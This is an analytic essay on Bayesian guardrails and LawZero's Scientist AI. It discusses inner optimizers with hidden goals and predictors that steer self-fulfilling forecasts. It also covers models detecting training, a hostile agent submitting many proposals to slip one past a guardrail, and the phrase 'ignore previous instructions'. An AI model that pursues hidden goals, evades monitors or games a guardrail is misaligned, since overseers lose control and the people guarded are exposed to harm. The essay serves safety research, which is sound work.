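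The game was also small enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly. In a realistic system that calculation is intractable, so a neural network would have to estimate the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues worry that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimates. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested a looser version of the guardrail, in which a world model's predictions help decide what a language-model agent may do. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. It sometimes made the agents complete fewer tasks, and it took much more computation.

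### Pessimistic agents

The idea of acting on the worst plausible theory comes from earlier work on AIXI-like agents. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that collects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. In the valve example, a 95% threshold would include the theories that the valve is sound and that it is worn, and a 99.5% threshold would include all three theories. Bengio's guardrail only vetoes actions that another system proposes, while the pessimistic agent uses the worst case to choose all its actions.

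Such an agent avoids anything new, so it could easily get stuck like Leike and Hutter's agent, which accepted a small reward forever because exploring seemed too risky. Cohen and Hutter therefore gave it a mentor, who could be a person. The agent lets the mentor decide when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than the agent would in its own worst case. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it letting the mentor decide falls towards zero.

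Under the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause any event, up to a chosen level of complexity, that has never happened before. The designers don't have to think of the event in advance. If no plant has ever exploded, the agent probably won't cause the first explosion, though its mentor might. But the theorem applies to breakthroughs as well as disasters, so the same pessimism could stop the agent from finding the first cure for a disease.

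Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could also make their guardrail less overcautious by demonstrating harmless actions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give some support for this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They prove that an agent can learn to act well where some mistakes are permanent, if it can ask for help and apply the answers to similar situations. Over time, it needs help with a shrinking share of its decisions.

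### When the true theory is missing

All the bounds on harm assume realizability, and a guardrail can fail badly without it. Suppose a guardrail includes only two theories about a valve, that it leaks on 0.1% of openings and that it leaks on 10%, and gives them equal prior probability. In fact, the valve has a seal that holds for exactly 100 openings and then fails. Each safe opening raises the probability the guardrail assigns to the 0.1% theory, which reaches 99.997% after 100 openings. The next opening is certain to cause a leak, but even the more cautious theory puts the risk at only 10%.

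A Bayesian in this position may also never settle on an answer. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin and a reasoner who considers only two theories, each with a differently biased coin. If one theory gives heads a 70% chance and the other 30%, a lead of ten heads makes the odds about 4,800 to 1 for the first theory, and a lead of ten tails makes the second equally favored. Over a long enough series of tosses, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the reasoner swings from near certainty in one wrong theory to near certainty in the other.

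*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online commentary on the guardrail, argues that nobody can check realizability without already solving the safety problem that the bound was supposed to address. Checking it means verifying that one of the system's theories models the world accurately enough wherever harm could occur. For a system that works in many fields, that amounts to verifying that its world model is adequate, which is that same safety problem. The commentary adds that if realizability fails, no weaker version of the bound still holds.

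Even if the true theory is not on the list, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, provided the data are independent. But closeness is measured over all the data, so one of these theories can predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. The charge of circularity is too strong for an ideal reasoner, because people can know that the truth is on a list without knowing which entry it is. For example, the truth is on AIXI's list if the world is computable. But the objection seems right for any system that people could actually run, because it would need a far shorter list.

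Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that a shorter list of hypotheses will leave out the true one because an agent is smaller than the world it lives in, as Demski and Garrabrant illustrated with Emmy. One reader objected that a learner can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to calculate its predictions. Another replied that such cases are contrived, and that any list people could write down and learn from is unlikely to include an exact description of the universe.

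### A richer set of theories

Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposes making the list of theories as broad as possible. Theories would be computer programs of any size, with shorter ones given a higher prior, as in AIXI. The AI would also read the scientific literature. It could then describe a known theory briefly by citing the paper that contains it, so human theories would have fairly high priors. If any human theory that fits the evidence predicted harm, the AI would consider that prediction. Engineers know that seals wear out, so this AI would probably have included the theory missing from the guardrail above.

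The guardrail blocks more safe actions when the list of theories is broad. With AIXI's prior, a theory 100 bits long starts with a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so a 99% guarantee would require an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-32}$. The guardrail would then have to keep some very strange theories, such as the theory that a valve will fail on its next opening, which fits any record of safe openings. Keeping this theory would have prevented the leak in the example, but it would also block every opening of a sound valve.

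Bengio considers missed theories the most serious danger, because the neural network that estimates the posterior may miss a plausible theory even if the prior includes it. Sampling from the network will not reveal the gap, since it rarely generates theories to which it assigns low probability. He suggests a separate search for missed theories.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim than Bengio's earlier work, defining safety relative to the Bayesian posterior rather than the truth. They accept that the posterior can be mistaken, and they leave open whether it would reflect the relevant hazards.

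### Robust inference

Statisticians have long known that their models are wrong and have developed ways to limit the damage. One method cited in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) is the power likelihood, which raises the probability of each observation to a power below 1 so that evidence counts for less. If the power is 0.1, the valve guardrail still gives the 10% theory a probability of 26% after 100 safe openings. Its average estimate is 2.7%, and it blocks the opening that would have caused the leak.

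But the weakened version succeeds only because it learns slowly. It takes 221 safe openings to bring the average below 1%, while ordinary updating takes 23. If the seal had lasted for 300 openings, both guardrails would have allowed the leak.

Other methods correct a bad prior. In an example from *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025), a reasoner estimates a quantity whose true value is 0, and the ordinary posterior concentrates around two wrong values, one positive and one negative. Limiting the penalty for moving away from the prior makes the estimates converge on 0. But the true value was already among the hypotheses. The method helps a reasoner that gave the truth too little prior probability, but it cannot supply a hypothesis that nobody included.

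### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, assumes that no theory will describe the whole world. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), she describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory developed to solve the problem of non-realizability. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might happen, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set.

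One such hypothesis might be that the valve is safe for the first 50 openings, and that afterwards the chance of a leak could be anything from 0 to 100%. This is true if the seal fails on the 101st opening, although the hypothesis doesn't include seals or the number 101. An agent that relied on this hypothesis would stop after 50 openings, giving up another 50 safe ones to avoid the leak.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a betting game against Omega, who can predict people's answers. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. The player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, expects to gain 5 cents on average, so he bets. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so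 he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose the question. She refuses to play because any bet loses money in the worst case.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). They tested it on a slot machine with two arms, one of which pays out more often. In a "risky" world, that arm also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The table shows how often each agent suffered this loss, and its median regret, which is how far its expected reward fell short of the best possible.

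| Chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who puts the chance at 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a bad prior caused, but when the world was usually safe, its caution made its median regret about 100 times as large. All the agents' hypotheses included both kinds of world, so this experiment tested the effect of a bad prior, not of a missing hypothesis.

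Infra-Bayesianism also still needs realizability. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, although each needs to describe only part of the world. This condition is much easier to meet, but designers have to decide how much each hypothesis leaves open. If a hypothesis is too narrow, it may exclude the truth, and if it is too wide, almost every plan has a terrible worst case.

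Kosoy and Pathak also asked how much computation such an agent needs. They found an efficient algorithm for one family of problems, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcomes must satisfy. They measured regret against the best reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Over $T$ rounds, total regret grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the version they solved, the possible outcomes form a ball. Small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball with a simplex (the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle), make it NP-hard.

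## Scientist AI: a Bayesian predictor without goals of its own

If the system that estimates a guardrail's probabilities had goals of its own, it could report a low risk for any action that served them. Bengio therefore wants to build a predictor without such goals. The idea of an advanced AI that answers questions and leaves action to people is older than his design.

### Tool AI

In his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky also argued that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. A user who dislikes the route can ask for another. Karnofsky thought an AGI could likewise calculate which action best achieves some aim and describe that action and its likely results, without carrying it out. An agent would make the same calculation and then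 carry out the action.

Yudkowsky replied a month later that this was harder than it sounded. A driver can easily see what a route involves, but a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of consequences, and the program would have to pick the few worth showing. The right choice depends on what people care about, so the design would still face much of the problem of specifying human values.

Karnofsky's tool lets people refuse a plan, which is useful, but it still searches for the most effective one. If its measure of success leaves out something important, the top-ranked plan may leave it out too, and a person who trusts the display will carry that plan out.

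The central component of Bengio's design only estimates how probable a statement is, and the design leaves out the search for a best action. Earlier work on "oracle AI" was mostly about how to confine a finished superintelligence so that it could only answer questions. Bengio would rather train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences.

### Intelligence without agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe Scientist AI as a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. They foresee using it to help scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and research how to build a superintelligence safely. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in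 check?*, LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces the unintended goals of today's models to two stages of training. The models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals along with the patterns in the text. Then they are trained by trial and error, with rewards for completing tasks and pleasing human raters. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both the imitation and the rewards.

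In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing, while the law of gravity has no preference about where an apple lands. LawZero wants its system to have a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

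*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed case, concentrating on the Predictor, the component that gives the probabilities. The Predictor takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", along with any context, and returns a number that should approximate the Bayesian posterior, which depends only on the prior and a fixed set of data. "Honest" here means that nothing else affects the answer, and an honest answer can still be wrong.

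### Recording who said what

Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a communication act, which records who said something and when. "The Earth is flat" becomes "the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the original claim is false. If someone flooded the internet with flat-Earth pages, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, but Scientist AI should mainly learn more about the people who write such pages.

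The Predictor treats the truth of the claim as an unknown to estimate. Suppose it gives a 20% prior to the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure. The manufacturer then announces that the drug works, but manufacturers announce this for 90% of drugs that work and 60% of those that don't, so the probability rises only to 27%. Next, an independent trial reports success. Trials do so for 80% of drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, so the probability rises to 86%. Reprinting the announcement a thousand times would barely change the estimate. Yudkowsky's 2001 design treated programmers' statements this way, and contextualization does the same for everyone's statements.

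Outside science and mathematics, the data contain few facts in this strict sense, so the Predictor might never learn to estimate truth in other fields. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second component, the Explainer, which proposes possible explanations for each record. If a record shows that someone claimed X, these explanations must include "X is true". Training should favour this explanation when people in many countries and languages make the same claim, because a single fact can explain all of those cases, whereas a predictor that only imitates has to account for each one separately.

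The paper calls this an assumption, and it is weakest where people repeat a belief for reasons unrelated to its truth. A popular myth also appears in many languages, and "people copy one another" is a compact explanation too. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when someone paraphrases or translates a question, or changes it from "is X true?" to "would this person say X?".

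They also specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm. Someone still has to write a program that can sort most of the world's text and decide, for instance, whether a table in a medical journal is a measurement or a claim about one. The default is to treat it as a claim, which limits the damage from mistakes but leaves fewer facts to learn from.

The Explainer also helps with hard questions, such as whether a conjecture is true. It might propose several sketches of a proof, and the Predictor then evaluates each step and averages over the results. The Explainer does not have to be neutral, because the Predictor checks whatever it proposes.

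### Training without regard to consequences

A predictor can be accurate for bad reasons. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer forecasting whether his own team will win. He can make sure he is right by forecasting a defeat and playing badly.

Training must therefore never reward a prediction for its effects, a rule LawZero calls consequence invariance. The training objective compares the Predictor's answers with what the fixed data support, and only the exact posterior gets a perfect score. The rule also covers how developers choose between versions. If they released ten versions for a month and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, they might be selecting the version that was best at making its forecasts come true. They may add the outcomes to the data for a later training run, but they may not use them to choose a version. A company that kept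 whichever version its customers liked best would break the same rule, and commercial pressure could plausibly lead a company to do this.

The paper also states the rule as a symmetry, and illustrates it with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The forecast affects the outcome. If the Predictor announces a 60% chance of "up", the chance becomes 60%, and the same holds for any announcement between 25% and 75%. All such forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one to give. A predictor with a hidden preference for the number 10 could announce 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and its forecasts would still be accurate.

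In this world, up and down are mirror images, so an invariant predictor that announces 75% at 3 must announce 25% at −3. The predictor that steers towards 10 breaks this rule because it announces 75% at both. But a predictor that steers towards zero announces 25% at 3 and 75% at −3, which the rule allows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Symmetries may be scarce for the outcomes that matter most. For example, it is hard to say what the exact mirror image of a world in which people have lost control of AI would be.

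The requirement applies to the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors by chance. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and difficult to test from outside. They have not worked out exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding effects.

### Withholding dangerous answers

A disinterested predictor would tell a poisoner whether a recipe works. LawZero therefore puts ordinary, readable code around the Predictor, which it calls the scaffold. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer, $p_1$, and how likely if it doesn't, $p_0$. It withholds the answer if the increase in the log-odds of harm reaches a threshold:

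$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\ \ge\ \alpha$$

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, and a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer is 1%, answering raises the log-odds of harm by 3.75. With a threshold of 0.1, the user gets no answer.

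Log-odds are a sensible scale for rare disasters, since doubling a risk of one in a million adds about 0.69 and the scaffold would withhold that answer too. The rule is more permissive when the risk is already high. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08 and would pass, but a hundred answers that each added 0.08 would raise it from 50% to above 99.9%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers can add up, and they treat a limit on the total as a separate condition that developers must check or assume. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is wrong when someone asks how to treat a poisoned child.

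### The safety bound

Training will not reach the exact posterior, so the paper analyzes how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. It fixes a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ above a chosen limit, compared with never answering.

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their loss, the score for how far their answers are from the posterior. Two quantities then matter:

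- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's connection strengths are random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training raises that fraction within a band.

The bound is their product:

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Suppose at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training. If training multiplies that fraction by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If the factor is 100 million, the bound is 10%, and at a billion it is 100%, which doesn't limit the risk at all.

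The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times what it was before, which was at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed the same bound. This holds at every step of training, and nobody disputes the arithmetic, but the theorem does not show that either factor is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be, and acknowledge that in practice nobody can compute them directly.

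They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to gravely harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 errors is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

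The paper calls this number illustrative and does not rely on independence, but the number is persuasive almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. One misconception, for example that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million had that misconception and it was enough to make the Predictor dangerous, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least one in a million. An appendix gives a more careful version in which dangerous Predictors become exponentially rarer as the number of possible questions grows. The appendix concedes that they can be far less rare if the network can make the harmful errors without increasing its loss much.

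The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training receives no signal about which Predictors are dangerous, so it can favour them only by accident. $C_{\text{bad}}$ compares only Predictors with similar losses, so it does not count the general shift towards accuracy. Still, training methods are biased towards some kinds of network for reasons nobody fully understands, and an accidental bias can be strong. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether, among networks with the same loss, anything the training algorithm responds to, such as the steepness of the loss, predicts a stand-in for danger.

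Experiments of this sort can refute the claim that the factors are small, but they cannot establish it. Untrained networks as accurate as a trained one are so rare that nobody could find them by random sampling. The paper also gives a simpler result that does not rely on the claim about $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computation the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes as safe as one that used the posterior. How safe that is depends on whether the posterior identifies the relevant dangers, and therefore on realizability.

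### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

Researchers have worried since 2019 that a network could develop a goal nobody rewarded, through an "inner optimizer", a part of the trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some aim. It might give accurate answers only as long as that served its aim. Fornasiere and colleagues reply that neither a randomly initialised network nor the posterior it is trained to approximate has coherent goals, so a goal would have to arise partway through training. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over time.

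The lack of memory helps less than it seems to, because a goal stored in the network's connections would influence every answer in the same direction, just as an agent and its exact copy make the same move without communicating. This is another way 10,000 errors could have a single cause. The safety paper replies that an inner optimizer, like any other source of coordinated errors, would be rare among Predictors with the same loss. That may be true, but it repeats the assumption about the two factors in the case where that assumption is hardest to believe without evidence.

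A related problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, is that a network may contain information its answers do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues rely on the Explainer to address this. It has to state its reasons in sentences, and the Predictor has to assign each sentence a probability that affects the final answer. An explanation that sounded plausible but did not support its conclusion would make these probabilities inconsistent, and training penalises inconsistency. If the network were relying on a hidden schemer to explain its data, that should appear in the sentences too.

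They admit that this solves only part of the problem, since a network might represent something that no sentence expresses. They argue that such knowledge does no harm unless it distorts the answers about safety, and that the bound covers those distortions. The explanations would at least give people something to inspect, unlike AIXI's formula or an ordinary network's connection strengths.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

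Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 90% chance if they panic, and they panic whenever the published risk is above 50%. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because customers would stay calm and the true risk would be 5%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be correct, so an AI that aimed only to be correct would have no reason to choose the harmless forecast of 5%.

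The scaffold, not the Predictor, makes this choice. During training, the Predictor answers hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system published a 90% chance of failure. The scaffold then finds the forecasts that would come true if published and selects one by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. Sometimes no forecast would come true, for instance if a rival reads it and always does the opposite. The scaffold can then publish the one with the smallest error.

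This is a good use of explicit design, because it moves a choice that could hide a preference into code that people can read. But the scheme depends on correct answers to the hypothetical questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this "remains an open problem".

### Learning causes without acting

Scientists learn what causes what by intervening, because observation alone may never show them. If the patients who receive a drug die more often than others, the drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest.

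Scientist AI does not run experiments, but its data include results from experiments that people have run, such as randomised trials. Where the data fit two theories equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues say that it averages them and has no drive to find out which is right. If a drug raises the survival rate by ten percentage points under one theory and lowers it by ten under the other, the average effect is zero. The Predictor can still report that the two theories conflict, and Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that such predictions can be used to design an experiment that would distinguish between them. People could then run the experiment and add the result to the next dataset.

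This works for medicine, although it is slower than letting an agent experiment for itself. It is less reassuring for dangers that have no precedent. The 2026 paper assumes that every future event arises from a causal mechanism that was already at work in the past. That assumption is reasonable for drugs and valves, but it is harder to check for the first AI capable of outwitting its supervisors, and testing it on such an AI would be dangerous.

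### What the guarantee leaves out

The argument covers only the danger that the Predictor itself acquires hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the argument is not an absolute guarantee and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

Such an agent would be easy to build. A user could list a thousand possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each is to make him rich, and have a short program carry out the best one. This agent would have whatever goal the user chose and would perform the same search as Karnofsky's tool. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the Predictor and forbid questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. A second copy of the system would filter out harmful questions.

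Honest mistakes matter more than their place on this list suggests, because LawZero intends the Predictor to guard other companies' agents. The safety argument assumes that harm requires many coordinated errors and that the Predictor has no reason to coordinate them. But a hostile agent could coordinate them. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful proposal in 10,000, at random. An agent that can think up 30,000 different harmful proposals has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, even though the Predictor is disinterested and its errors are rare and unrelated. Bengio and colleagues expect some resistance to trickery, because the system treats "ignore previous instructions" as something somebody wrote, not as a command. But they leave adversarial questions to future work.

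The designers must also define harm. They can do so in ordinary language, and the Predictor can consider several interpretations of the definition and allow for the worst. Bengio and colleagues still call choosing a definition very difficult, and say that one able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

### Experiments so far

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from a working Scientist AI. The one experiment it described tested existing Llama, Qwen and Olmo language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence of a text, either by switching off some of its units or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it was. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn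 from a few examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

Developers sometimes switch off units during training, so a model that detects this might be able to tell when it is being trained. The finding supports Bengio's worries about current models, but it provides no evidence about whether contextualization works or how large $C_{\text{bad}}$ is.

### Would it arrive in time?

Companies already sell agents, and customers want systems that act. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. Even if the design is sound, a more dangerous system may arrive first, or companies may ignore a predictor that can't do the work their agents do.

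Bengio's main answer is that Scientist AI does not have to win the race to AGI. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if society builds agentic AGI despite the risks, it can still place a trustworthy guardrail over the agents. Their plan includes a section on "anytime preparedness" because nobody knows when the danger will come. According to Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*, Bengio planned to start with open-source models and eventually build a guardrail at least as capable as the systems it monitors. Funding has also become less of an obstacle, since Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*.

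The 2026 paper argues that Scientist AI could be competitive because it could use the same architectures, data and computing power as a language model and need not predict any worse. Any agency that customers want would go into the scaffold, where people can read it. Bengio also calls for effective regulation, and in an open letter in October, Bengio (2026) urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies.

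A guardrail deals with the problem of lateness better than a rival AGI would, but it helps only where companies install it, like the gatekeeper that Britain's Safeguarded AI programme moved away from. Building one quickly also conflicts with the safety argument. The quick way is to retrain an existing language model, which has already learned from human text in the way that Bengio blames for unintended goals. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from such a model, though they think experiments with one could provide useful evidence. The bound therefore does not cover the version that might be ready soon, because it describes a Predictor that has to be trained from scratch on data that nobody yet has an algorithm to prepare.
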